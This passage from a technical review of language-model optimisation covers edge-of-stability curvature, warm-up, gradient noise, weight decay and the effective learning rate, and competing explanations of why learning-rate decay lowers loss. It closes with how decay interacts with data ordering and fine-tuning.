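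At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation around the current weights and simulated training on it with learning rates above and below the real one. In one example, the simulation remained stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the real rate was close to the largest stable one.

Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pre-training and had to cancel it before running the simulations, because it always makes a quadratic approximation diverge. If the curvature λ is negative, the factor 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 at any positive learning rate η. After warm-up, the most negative curvature was at most about a tenth the size of the most positive. Real training remained stable, presumably because the loss doesn't keep curving downwards far from the current weights.

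Many but not all checkpoints were at the edge. A large enough cut in the learning rate moved training away from the edge for the rest of the run, but after smaller cuts it sometimes returned. Models trained with small batches were not at the edge after early training.

The learning rate can exceed the estimated limit without making training diverge. With a peak learning rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was on average about a tenth of the actual learning rate. The quadratic approximation predicted that training would diverge, but it instead finished with a higher loss than at lower rates.

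### Why training starts with a warm-up

Developers usually start with a very low learning rate and raise it over hundreds or thousands of steps, a process called warm-up. To find out why this helps, Zhou and colleagues trained models with 93 and 170 million parameters using a warm-up of just 16 steps. At peak learning rates from about 0.0005 to 0.008, the loss stopped falling near the end of the warm-up. Higher rates also produced larger spikes in the loss.

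The sharpness was very low at initialisation, jumped after the first update and then fell rapidly. A learning rate that is too high for the first few steps can therefore be safe later. Zhou and colleagues found the same early fall in models with 270 million and 530 million parameters, and with other optimisers.

The stability calculation also explains why the loss can stop falling without diverging. If the preconditioned sharpness stays at or below Λ during a step, and no curvature is negative, the guaranteed fall in loss is proportional to

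η(1 − ½ηΛ)

The guaranteed decrease in loss is largest at η = 1/Λ and falls to zero at η = 2/Λ, so a step near the upper limit may barely reduce the loss.

Higher peak learning rates need a flatter loss, so they should also need a longer warm-up. Zhou and colleagues varied both and found that the best warm-up length was proportional to the peak rate for rates between about 0.0005 and 0.004. Doubling the rate again to 0.008 left the best length unchanged at 1,024 steps.

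Their theory concerns preconditioned sharpness, but their plots show ordinary sharpness, which doesn't determine the limit for AdamW. Kalra and colleagues did measure preconditioned sharpness in similar models. It fell during warm-up, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose when the learning rate fell.

This suggests that, besides allowing time for the sharpness to fall, the rising learning rate during warm-up may itself push the weights into flatter regions, as the bouncing in the valley does. A slow warm-up would do this through small oscillations, whereas a fast one would cause a spike.

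Other researchers have attributed the need for warm-up to details of momentum and to early gradients that point in similar directions. Zhou and colleagues still saw spikes with Muon, so the cause is not specific to AdamW. But none of these experiments changed the sharpness independently of the learning rate, so they don't show how much of warm-up's benefit comes from curvature.

### When sharpness falls and when it rises

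Kalra and colleagues' results suggest that sharpness falls early in training and later rises towards the edge of stability, which would reconcile the early fall with the earlier finding that sharpness rises. They studied checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, a language model trained on 4 trillion tokens. Its curvature fell rapidly at first, then rose throughout the rest of pre-training and a further training stage on 50 billion tokens.

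The learning-rate schedule helps explain the later rise. OLMo-2's learning rate declined for nearly the whole run, so the limit 2/η kept rising and allowed more curvature. Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so the limit stayed the same.

The studies also use different measures of curvature. Calculating the sharpness of a 7-billion-parameter model takes a lot of compute, so Kalra and colleagues instead found the lowest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss, and divided 2 by that rate. This takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. The result measures the curvature along the update, which is usually lower than the sharpness. It can rise without any change in sharpness if the updates point more towards directions of high curvature.

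With Adam, the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at the limit, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out.

### Gradient noise and batch size

Even a stable learning rate can be too high because of gradient noise. In the example with one weight, suppose the gradient from a single training example has a random error with variance σ². Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to σ²/B. After many steps, the average of w² stops changing, so it must satisfy

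⟨w²⟩ = (1 − ηλ)²⟨w²⟩ + η²σ²/B

Solving for ⟨w²⟩ and multiplying by ½λ gives the average extra loss:

ησ² / (2B(2 − ηλ))

If the learning rate η is far below the limit 2/λ, the extra loss from noise is about ησ²/(4B), so halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves it. As η approaches the limit, the extra loss grows without bound. Higher curvature lowers the limit, so it also makes noise more harmful at a given learning rate.

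Batch size may therefore determine whether noise or curvature limits the learning rate. With small batches, noise could make a learning rate undesirable even if it is well below the level at which training becomes unstable. Gradients from large batches have little noise, so curvature would be the main limit.

Cai and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their experiments on five data sets, training reached the edge of stability only above a certain batch size. This threshold tended to be higher on data sets where larger batches could still reach nearly the best final loss. But the researchers also adjusted the learning rate, weight decay and β₂ for each batch size, so noise may not be the only cause.

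### Deeper and wider basins

Noise can also affect which minimum the weights end up near. Zhou and colleagues analysed a simplified optimiser that takes infinitely small steps and runs for long enough to move between different basins (regions around separate minima). The probability of finding it in a basin with minimum loss L and Hessian H is proportional to

exp(−F/τ), where F = L + (τ/2) log det H

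The noise level τ is proportional to η/B. The determinant of H is the product of the curvatures in all directions, so the second term penalises narrow basins. This penalty grows with the noise.

A one-dimensional loss might have two basins, a deep, narrow one with a loss of 2.0 and a curvature of 100, and a shallow, wide one with a loss of 2.1 and a curvature of 1. The optimiser spends 79% of its time in the wide basin when τ = 0.1, but 94% in the deep one when τ = 0.02.

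Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction by training 170-million-parameter models for 20,480 steps with batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Larger batches led to a lower loss but narrower basins, meaning that the loss rose faster when the weights moved in a random direction.

This is only weak evidence for the theory, because the number of steps was the same for every batch size. Runs with the largest batches used about 160 billion tokens and those with the smallest about 10 billion, so the lower loss could come from more data. The width of a basin measured this way also depends on the size of the weights.

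In a more direct test, Zhou and colleagues reduced η/B partway through training by either dividing the learning rate by 16 or multiplying the batch size by 16. The validation losses followed very similar curves, regardless of when they made the change. Both dividing the learning rate by 4 and multiplying the batch size by 4 in the same run also gave nearly the same curve. Dividing the learning rate by 4 alone did not, as one would expect if the ratio is what matters.

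With a fixed preconditioner, both changes reduce the noise and the average movement per token by the same factor. The losses should therefore match even if the weights stay within a single basin, so the result doesn't show that they move between basins. This argument is only approximate for AdamW, because its preconditioner depends on the noise.

The equivalence suggests that developers can increase the batch size late in training instead of lowering the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues increased the batch size in stages to 7.8 million tokens and reached nearly the same loss as with batches of that size throughout, using about a quarter of the tokens. These runs kept the learning rate constant after warm-up. The saving would probably be smaller in an ordinary run, where the falling learning rate already reduces the noise.

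### Weight decay and the effective learning rate

The same update can have a large or small effect depending on the size of the weights. Suppose a normalisation layer follows a weight matrix W, so that doubling every weight leaves the network's output unchanged. Only the direction of W then matters, and an update of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. The effective learning rate is therefore

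η / ‖W‖

where the norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A learning rate of 0.001 with a norm of 50 gives 0.00002. A learning rate of 0.002 with a norm of 100 also gives 0.00002, so the two settings turn the matrix equally fast.

This formula applies to optimisers such as Adam and Muon, whose updates don't shrink when all the gradients do. In gradient descent, doubling the weights also halves the gradient, so the relevant ratio is η/‖W‖².

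Without weight decay, the norm tends to grow during training. If each update U is perpendicular to W, a step increases ‖W‖² by η²‖U‖². Weight decay multiplies W by 1 − ηγ, which reduces ‖W‖² by about 2ηγ‖W‖². The two effects balance when

η‖U‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2ηγ)

The left side is the length of the update relative to the weights. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this ratio is 0.014, so each step turns the matrix by about 0.8 degrees. Quadrupling the weight decay doubles this angle. Real updates are not exactly perpendicular to the weights, but the calculation shows why weight decay can speed up learning.

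### Runs with the same effective learning rate

Transformers don't fully satisfy the assumption that only the direction of the weights matters. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so doubling the output changes the sum. Larger readout weights also make the model's predictions more confident.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how well the ratio works anyway. After warm-up, they gave some runs learning rates that rose, fell or oscillated relative to a reference run. They rescaled the weight matrices in these runs after every step to keep the effective learning rate the same as in the reference run.

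The loss curves nearly coincided, with a median gap in training loss of 0.0025 across 26 comparisons and every gap below 0.005. The comparisons covered dense transformers, a mixture-of-experts model and a hybrid with linear attention, ranging from 100 million to one billion parameters. The optimisers were AdamW, Muon and Signum, a form of sign descent with momentum.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues repeated one 124-million-parameter configuration with different random seeds. Changing the initial weights produced an average loss gap of 0.011, and changing the data order produced one of 0.016. The gaps between the matched runs are therefore small compared with ordinary variation between runs. However, the matched runs shared the same initial weights and data order, and the researchers smoothed the loss curves before comparing them, so a separate training run with the same effective learning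 rate would not match this closely.

The match also depends on the architecture. The standard models normalised queries and keys before comparing them, and their other normalisation layers used learned gains, which multiply each coordinate after normalisation. The table shows the average gap when Liu and colleagues changed these features in the 124-million-parameter model.

| Model | Average gap in loss |
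|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0023 |
| Without query-key normalisation | 0.0052 |
| Without query-key normalisation and with fixed gains | 0.0184 |

Fixing the gains brings the network closer to scale invariance, where rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged. If the match came from scale invariance, this change should have improved it, but the gap more than tripled. Scale invariance alone therefore can't explain the result.

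The gains may adapt to compensate for changes in the size of the weight matrices. This would take time, which fits another experiment where the learning rate and the norm oscillated together during training. The gap increased from 0.0028 with 2 cycles to 0.0075 with 32.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weight decay works through the effective learning rate. They trained one model with a weight decay of 0.1 and another with none, adjusting only the second model's learning rate so that both had the same effective learning rate. The models' losses differed by 0.0048 on average.

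They did the same with Hyperball, a method that keeps each weight matrix at a fixed norm. After a brief initial difference, the loss of a Muon run with ordinary weight decay matched that of a Muon run with Hyperball to within 0.0012 on average. So both methods seem to affect the training loss mainly by changing the effective learning rate. These experiments measured only the loss, so the models could still differ in their representations or in what they learned.

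The results also make optimisers harder to compare. Without weight decay, as in Wang and colleagues' ablation, weight norms can grow at different speeds with Muon and Adam. Some of Muon's advantage in that ablation may therefore come from the effective learning rate rather than the direction of the updates.

### Why a run can start worse and finish better

Models trained with weight decay often have a higher loss than models trained without it for much of training, but a lower loss near the end. The analysis of curvature and noise helps explain this. Weight decay limits the growth of the weight norm, which keeps the effective learning rate higher. The model therefore makes faster progress along directions with low curvature, but its weights also fluctuate more. At first, the extra loss from these fluctuations can outweigh the progress. When the learning rate falls, the fluctuations shrink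 and the loss drops below that of the model without weight decay.

If this explanation is correct, the model needs enough time at a low learning rate for the fluctuations to fade. Liu and colleagues tested this with a 135-million-parameter model by varying the length of the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. The model with weight decay still ended with a higher loss than the one without it when this phase took up the last 10% of training, but with a lower loss when it took up 30%. A formula that predicts the loss from the schedule leads to the same explanation.

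In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the weight norm close to that of a run with a weight decay of 0.3, then let it grow faster late in training. This lowered the effective learning rate more quickly at the end. The final loss was lower than with ordinary weight decay even though the weights were larger, so small weights are not beneficial in themselves.

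## Why lowering the learning rate at the end reduces the loss

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and the loss then falls faster than it has for most of the run. The effect is clearest with a warm-up-stable-decay schedule, which raises the rate at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly over roughly the last 10% to 20% of the steps. During the constant phase, the loss falls slowly and stays above that of a run with a cosine schedule, where the rate declines gradually after warm-up. The loss then drops sharply in the decay phase, often ending below that of the cosine run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, name DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 as models trained with schedules of this kind.

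The constant phase must therefore make progress that doesn't show in the loss at the time. There are several explanations of what this progress is, and they predict very similar loss curves.

### A river in a steep valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, compare the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The simplest version has two weights, x and y, and the loss

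L = ½hy² − cx

Here x is the position along the river, which slopes gently downhill, and y is the distance from the river. The sides of the valley are steep, with curvature h. Gradient noise acts only on y.

A step with learning rate η moves x forward by ηc, which lowers the loss by ηc². With c = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the loss falls by 0.00025 per step, or 0.25 in 1,000 steps. Meanwhile, the noise keeps pushing y away from the river. The formula for the extra loss from noise in a single weight applies here too:

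ησ² / (2(2 − ηh))

With h = 10 and a noise variance σ² of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives an extra loss of 0.05. A rate of 0.01 reduces the extra loss to about 0.003 but makes the gain along the river ten times smaller. The table compares these two rates with a schedule that uses 0.1 for 900 steps and 0.01 for the last 100.

| Learning rate | Gain along the river | Extra loss from bouncing | Change in loss |
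|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.250 | 0.050 | −0.200 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.025 | 0.003 | −0.022 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 | 0.228 | 0.003 | −0.225 |

The combined schedule keeps about nine tenths of the gain from the high rate and removes almost all of the extra loss. It also produces the sudden drop. The loss falls by about 0.042 in the first ten steps after the cut, while the same fall takes nearly 170 steps at the high rate. Early in the run, the low rate gives a lower loss, because the high rate needs about 210 steps of progress to offset the extra loss from its larger bounces.

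The bouncing calms faster than with an abrupt cut if each step uses the learning rate that minimises the average of y² after that step. 1/η then rises by h at each step. Starting from 0.1, the rates are 0.05, 0.033, 0.025 and so on, and the extra loss after n steps is 0.05/(n + 1). Wen and colleagues use a decay of this shape in their experiments, with 1/η rising linearly.

Wen and colleagues also prove a more general result for SGD in networks with many weights. Progress along the river is roughly proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far, while the extra loss is proportional to the current rate. The proof requires a small learning rate, a straight river, no noise along it and equally strong noise in every other direction. They expect the result to hold for curved rivers too, but have shown this only in a small numerical example.

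### Evidence from training runs

If the weights bounce from side to side, a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase should pass closer to the river than either checkpoint. In the two-weight example, y² at the midpoint between two independent positions is half as large on average, so the extra loss is 0.025 instead of 0.05. A line from the start of the decay to its end should instead run down the side of the valley.

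Wen and colleagues tested this with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. They trained it at a constant learning rate to 25 billion tokens, then started a second run from the 20-billion-token checkpoint and lowered the rate over the next 5 billion. The loss dipped and rose again between the constant-rate checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, but fell smoothly between the start and end of the decay.

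This is good evidence that the weights bounce, but weaker evidence for the river, since weights bouncing around the bottom of an ordinary bowl would produce the same dip.

The valley also needs steep and flat directions to exist for some reason, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they come from differences in how predictable the next token is. In their example, a model learns the distribution of residents' names in each of many cities. At the best solution, the total curvature of a city's loss is

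1 − Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. A city where 95% of people are called Ken and the rest share one other name has a curvature of 0.095. With ten equally common names, the curvature is 0.9. Facts with a single right answer therefore lie in flat directions, where a high learning rate helps. Uncertain predictions lie in steep directions, where it causes large fluctuations in the probabilities.

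Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences about such cities, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decay reduced the loss more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388). For the most predictable cities, the constant rate gave a slightly lower loss. Both results fit the theory, although the correlation is moderate and the sentences were artificial.

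Developers who want to continue a warm-up-stable-decay run normally go back to the last checkpoint before the decay. Another prediction is that this wastes useful training, because the decay phase also makes some progress along the river. Wen and colleagues instead raised the learning rate again and continued from the decayed checkpoint, using models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and stopping at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens.

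The losses were within 0.006 of those from separate cosine runs planned for each length. With the same total compute, the method also did slightly better than going back in all but the smallest comparison. Raising the rate again therefore brings back the bouncing but doesn't undo the progress, as the valley account predicts.

### Keeping track of old noise

A network has many different curvatures, so a single steep direction describes it only crudely. Li and colleagues derived a formula for a model with a range of curvatures. Their model, a form of kernel regression, predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features and learns only the weights. The jth feature has curvature j^(−β), so a few directions are steep and many are nearly flat.

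They measure training time by the sum of the learning rates, t, because a step with twice the rate moves the weights about twice as far. The derivation then has three steps:

1. In a direction with curvature λ, the squared error shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt).
2. The noise in that direction has a variance proportional to λ, and the loss multiplies the squared displacement by λ again. Noise added at time z therefore contributes λ²e^(−2λ(t−z)) to the loss at time t.
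3. Adding up many directions turns these exponentials into power laws, because the steep directions finish quickly and the flat ones take over.

The result is the functional scaling law. For a model of fixed size, one can write the loss after k steps as

L(k) = L∞ + S(t(k)) + Σ K(t(k) − t(j)) η(j)²

where the sum runs over all steps j up to k. L∞ is the loss that remains however long training lasts. The learning term S falls roughly as t^(−s), where a smaller s means a harder task. Each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and the forgetting kernel K gives the weight that this noise still has. In Li and colleagues' model

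K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2 − 1/β))

With β = 2, noise falls to an eighth of its original weight once the learning rates have added up to 3, and to a sixty-fourth once they have added up to 15. Lowering the learning rate adds less new noise but also makes old noise fade more slowly, so the learning rate can be lowered too quickly as well as too slowly.

### What the law implies for different schedules

With a constant rate η, the law for n steps with batch size B becomes

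excess loss ≈ M^(−sβ) + (ηn)^(−s) + ησ²/B

up to constant factors, where M is the number of features in the model. A lower rate reduces the last term but increases the middle one. Tuning the rate for each amount of data D gives an excess that falls only as D^(−s/(s+1)).

Exponential decay reduces the noise much further, but it also reduces the effective training time. If the rate falls over 10,000 steps to a ten-thousandth of its peak, the learning rates add up to only 11% of the total for a constant peak rate. A schedule that stays at the peak for 90% of the run keeps at least 90% of that total, and its decay can still be long enough for the earlier noise to fade.

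The table gives the excess loss on hard tasks (s < 1 − 1/β) with a large enough model and the best peak learning rate. The last two columns use s = 0.5 and β = 4, which Li and colleagues also simulated.

| Schedule | Excess loss | For s = 0.5 | Reduction with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | D^(−s/(s+1)) | D^(−1/3) | 4.6 times |
| Exponential decay | (D/log D)^(−s) | (D/log D)^(−1/2) | Less than 10 times |
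| Warm-up, stable, decay | D^(−s) | D^(−1/2) | 10 times |

The simulations matched these predictions. On hard tasks, the decay also needs a smaller share of the run as data grows. On easier tasks, the decay needs a fixed share of the run, and the warm-up-stable-decay schedule improves on exponential decay only by a logarithmic factor.

Li and colleagues then applied the formula to language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. In the main test, they trained Llama models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. For each size, they fitted the constants to one run in which the learning rate dropped by a factor of √10 after 80% of the tokens and again after 90%. The fitted formula accurately predicted the loss curves of a cosine run and a warm-up-stable-decay run.

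They also searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss for a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion parameters. The schedule they found keeps the learning rate constant for a long phase, then decays it to far below the usual 10% of its peak. It beat all three ordinary schedules when they trained the model with it.

These predictions are useful, but they don't show that a transformer learns like kernel regression. A transformer's features change during training, and Li and colleagues fitted the constants to the loss curves instead of deriving them from measured curvatures. The tests support separating learning from fading noise more than they support the kernel regression model.

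### Predicting runs with fixed weight norms

Liu and colleagues tested whether the functional scaling law predicts the loss better with the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the weight norm. They trained a 124-million-parameter model ten times for 42,000 steps. Eight runs used ordinary training, half of them with weight decay, and two used Hyperball, which keeps the weight norms fixed. They fitted the law's seven constants to four of the ordinary runs, once with the plain learning rate and once with the effective rate, and predicted the other six without refitting. The table shows the average root-mean-square error in the predicted loss.

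| Runs | Plain rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four used for fitting | 0.0183 | 0.0131 |
| Four other ordinary runs | 0.0239 | 0.0133 |
| Two Hyperball runs | 0.2508 | 0.0212 |

Liu and colleagues report that the error on the Hyperball runs was 12.9 times larger with the plain rate, but the averages in the table give a factor of 11.8. The reported figure is close to the mean of the two runs' separate ratios, 5.6 and 20.0.

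Either factor overstates how much the effective rate explains. Hyperball rescales each update before multiplying it by the learning rate, so a rate of 0.002 with Hyperball isn't comparable to the same rate in ordinary training, and a formula that treats the two as equal was likely to fail. The error of 0.0212 is more impressive, because it shows that constants fitted without Hyperball still worked with it after the conversion. However, the test covers only two runs at one model size, and it isn't a complete forecast because the effective rate depends on norms that Liu and colleagues measured during the runs they were predicting.

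### The multi-power law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, found a similar formula through experiments. They compared each run with a constant-rate run at the point where the learning rates, summed over all steps so far, reached the same total. For example, 1,000 steps at 0.001 followed by 500 at 0.0005 correspond to 1,250 steps at 0.001. The two losses are similar, but the run with the lower final rate has the lower loss.

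At first, this advantage seemed proportional to the total reduction in the rate. That would make the loss drop instantly after an abrupt cut, whereas in real runs it declines over many steps. Luo and colleagues therefore gave each cut an effect that builds up gradually:

L(t) = L₀ + A S(t)^(−α) − B Σ (η(k−1) − η(k)) G(k, t)

G(k, t) = 1 − (1 + C η(k)^(−κ) S(k, t))^(−δ)

S(t) is the sum of all learning rates up to step t, and S(k, t) is the sum since the cut at step k. G starts near 0 and approaches 1, so each cut eventually lowers the loss by B times the cut's size.

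Luo and colleagues fitted the constants to at most three runs and could then accurately predict the loss curves of other schedules. They also used the formula to design a schedule for a 400-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. It had a long constant phase and a final decay, like Li and colleagues' schedule, and it beat the cosine schedule and two tuned warm-up-stable-decay schedules.

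The similarity is not a coincidence. In the functional scaling law, suppose the learning rate drops from η₁ to η₂. Compared with a run without the cut at the same sum of learning rates, the noise term is lower by an amount proportional to

(η₁ − η₂) F(u)

where u is the sum of the learning rates since the cut and F(u) is the area under K from 0 to u. Like G, F rises and levels off. Li and colleagues call the two laws nearly equivalent after this change of form. Their theory thus offers a reason for Luo and colleagues' formula, but the formula's success is not independent evidence for the theory.

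### Bounds from convex optimisation

Another account uses general results about convex functions, whose graphs never rise above a straight line between two of their points. If L is convex and w* is its minimum, the gradient g at any point w satisfies

g · (w − w*) ≥ L(w) − L(w*)

A step of gradient descent changes the squared distance to w* by −2η g · (w − w*) + η²‖g‖². Adding up these changes over a run shows that the average excess loss, with each step weighted by its learning rate, is at most

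(R² + G² Σ η²) / (2 Σ η)

where R is the initial distance to w* and G is the largest gradient norm. For T steps at a constant rate, the bound is R²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. The first part falls as the learning rates add up, and the second is proportional to the rate, just as in the river valley. Minimising it gives η = R/(G√T), so a run four times as long should use half the rate. This bound is for the average over a run. The standard bound for the final weights has an additional logarithmic factor with a constant rate, which a suitable decay to zero removes.

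*Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) uses a bound for the final weights to predict the loss and the best learning rate. Its scaling laws extrapolate to runs up to 80 times as long and models up to 70 times as large.

This works even though the loss of a neural network is not convex, because the derivation needs the inequality to hold only between w* and the points that training visits. Bu and colleagues find that training becomes weakly convex after a short initial period. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that negative curvature is small after warm-up.

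A bound only limits how high the loss can be, so the true loss could be far below it or follow a different curve. Experiments show that the bound predicts actual losses, but the theory doesn't explain why. The account is compatible with the other theories. The two-weight valley and the kernel regression model both have convex losses, so the sudden drop doesn't require a non-convex landscape.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

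Fitting a few more loss curves well would do little to decide between these explanations, because they all contain one part that improves as the sum of the learning rates grows and another that shrinks when the rate falls. They differ more in how quickly the second part shrinks, what causes it and what happens if training continues.

The speed at which old noise fades is the easiest to test. In a valley with a single curvature h, the noise fades in proportion to e^(−2ht), so it soon becomes negligible. Under the functional scaling law, it takes much longer to fade. One could cut the learning rate abruptly, hold it at the lower value for a long time and compare the fall in loss with both predictions.

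An earlier result supports slow forgetting. In Liu and colleagues' 135-million-parameter model, weight decay helped when the final phase lasted 30% of the run but not when it lasted 10%. If the bouncing faded within tens of steps, as it does in the two-weight example, the longer phase would have made little difference.

The functional scaling law and the multi-power law also differ slightly on how quickly a cut in the learning rate reduces the loss. Suppose two runs cut the same learning rate, one to a half and the other to a tenth. In the functional scaling law, the fraction of the eventual loss reduction achieved so far depends only on the sum of the learning rates since the cut. In the multi-power law, it also depends on the new rate, unless the exponent κ is zero. Plotting this fraction against that sum for both runs would show whether the extra exponent is needed.

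Changing the batch size tests whether gradient noise explains why decaying the learning rate lowers the loss. In the river-valley account and the functional scaling law, larger batches reduce the noise, so the decay should lower the loss by less. The convex bound depends on the size of the whole gradient, which doesn't vanish even without noise. Zhou and colleagues' finding that a larger batch could replace a lower learning rate supports the accounts based on noise. With very large batches, though, training can reach the edge of stability, where curvature alone makes the weights oscillate, and decay might then help for a reason other than noise.

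The most informative test may be to continue training two models that have equal loss. Wen and colleagues did a version of this with 600-million-parameter models. They trained one with a cosine schedule and one with a warm-up-stable-decay schedule, each on 50 billion tokens, and the validation losses were similar. They then trained both models on another 50 billion tokens with each type of schedule. The model that had started with warm-up-stable-decay reached a lower loss with both schedules.

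A valley with one curvature can't explain this. Both models ended their first phase at the same low learning rate, so in such a valley they would be equally close to the river. Equal losses would then mean that they were also equally far along it, and they would make the same progress afterwards. Wen and colleagues suggest that spending too long at a low learning rate harms a model in a way that the loss doesn't show.

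The functional scaling law allows a simpler explanation. The learning rates in the cosine run add up to about 55% of what a constant peak rate would give, compared with about 93% in the other run. The other model could therefore have learned more while still carrying more noise from earlier steps, and its advantage would appear as that noise faded. If so, the cosine model was only behind in its training, and training it for longer at a high rate should let it catch up.

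## How learning-rate decay affects data order, fine-tuning and quantisation

Lowering the learning rate at the end of pre-training reduces the pre-training loss, which is how developers mostly judge a schedule. But several recent experiments suggest that this decay also makes models less able to withstand fine-tuning, which nearly all models go through, and compression, which developers often apply before use. The order of the training text also matters under decay, because the model takes small steps on whatever comes last.

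### Small steps on the last text

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of training, it is down to a quarter of its peak when 5% of the run is left. The model therefore trains on the last 5% of the text at an average of 12.5% of the peak rate. This stretch accounts for only 0.7% of the learning rate summed over the whole run.

Learning-rate decay makes updates smaller late in training, but developers often save their best text for the end. Many now train on web pages for a long phase, then on a smaller, higher-quality collection for a shorter phase called mid-training. The model has less time to forget text it sees late, so the best position for good text depends on how this advantage compares with the effect of smaller updates.

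Weight decay makes old updates fade. With learning rate η and weight decay strength γ, an update from k steps ago keeps roughly e^(−ηγk) of its size, which is about 37% after 10,000 steps if η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) links this timescale to the final model's loss on each batch it trained on. When the learning rate drops in steps, that loss can be lowest on batches from well before the end. In the paper's experiments, each model saw the same high-quality text in a different tenth of its training run, and validation loss was best when the text came where the loss on training batches was lowest. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also found that, with linear decay to zero, the final model's loss was lowest on training batches from slightly before the final phase.

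### Sorting text by quality

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. They presented the text either in random order or sorted from low to high quality, using scores from a classifier.

With a constant learning rate, sorting the training data from low to high quality clearly lowered the validation loss. The benefit largely disappeared with a warm-up-stable-decay schedule that ended near zero, and sorting helped even less with a cosine schedule. The benefit shrank steadily as the decay became longer or the final rate lower. Some of the benefit at a constant rate probably came from finishing on text that resembled the validation text, which was also high quality.

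Benchmarks avoid that problem. The table gives the average accuracy on eight of them, in per cent.

| Schedule | Random order | Sorted order |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Warm-up, stable, decay | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with averaged weights | 49.94 | 50.95 |

For the last row, Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights of the last six checkpoints. Averaging reduces noise without shrinking the steps. In the two-weight valley, the average of six independent positions has a sixth of the extra loss of a single position. Sorting added 1.0 point in this setting, but it also added 0.6 points with the cosine schedule, where it should have helped least. The benchmark results support the explanation less clearly than the loss curves do.

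Moderate decay, to about a third of the peak rate, also worked. In a mid-training experiment, Luo and colleagues combined it with sorted text and weight averaging, and gained 1.68 points over random order with ordinary decay (their abstract gives 1.64).

### Choosing both schedules together

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) varied both schedules in more than 250 runs. The main model had 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. Depending on the run, the mathematical text either came all at the end or started earlier and was mixed with web text in the same batches.

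Mixing gave a lower final loss on mathematics when the learning rate fell throughout this second phase, but putting all the mathematics at the end was better when the rate stayed constant. Step sizes can explain the difference. Suppose mathematics makes up 10% of the phase and the rate falls linearly to zero. If the mathematics all comes at the end, the model trains on it at an average of 5% of the peak rate. If it is mixed evenly with web text over the last 20% of the phase, the average is 10%. With a constant rate, mixing doesn't make the steps larger and only gives the model more time to forget the mathematics.

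In all 19 sweeps, keeping the learning rate high after the mathematics entered and lowering it near the end beat both a constant rate and a decay that began as soon as the mathematics entered. After an abrupt switch to the new mixture, the best decay covered the last 40% of the period with mathematics. When the share of mathematics rose gradually from zero, the best decay covered the last 20%. The number of decay steps was about the same in both cases, because the gradual version needs a period twice as long to use the same amount of mathematical text. In a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters, the best decay covered the last 20% after an abrupt switch and the last 10% with a gradual rise.

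These results are about the loss on mathematics. With a constant learning rate, concentrating the mathematics at the end of training raised the loss on web text, so a developer who wants a good general model might choose differently.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which the developers raised the share of curated text in the last 10% of the run. This gave the best benchmark score with a warm-up-stable-decay schedule but slightly lowered the score with a cosine schedule. Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak learning rate. If the warm-up-stable-decay schedule's decay was linear, its learning rate averaged 55% of the peak while the model trained on the curated text, compared with about 11% under cosine. The developers likewise suspect that the learning rate in the cosine run was by then too low for the model to adapt to the new text.

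### Fine-tuning models that never decayed

In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues compared a constant learning rate with cosine, linear and warm-up-stable-decay schedules. Every schedule peaked at 0.0003, and the decaying ones ended at zero or at 10% of the peak. The team pre-trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, then trained each on example instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), with a learning rate tuned separately for each model.

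The table compares the constant-rate model with the best decayed model on each measure. Benchmark differences are in points. In the mid-training rows, the constant-rate model's learning rate stayed constant through both phases.

| Model and training | Loss before fine-tuning | Benchmarks before | Benchmarks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
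| 1 billion, with mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
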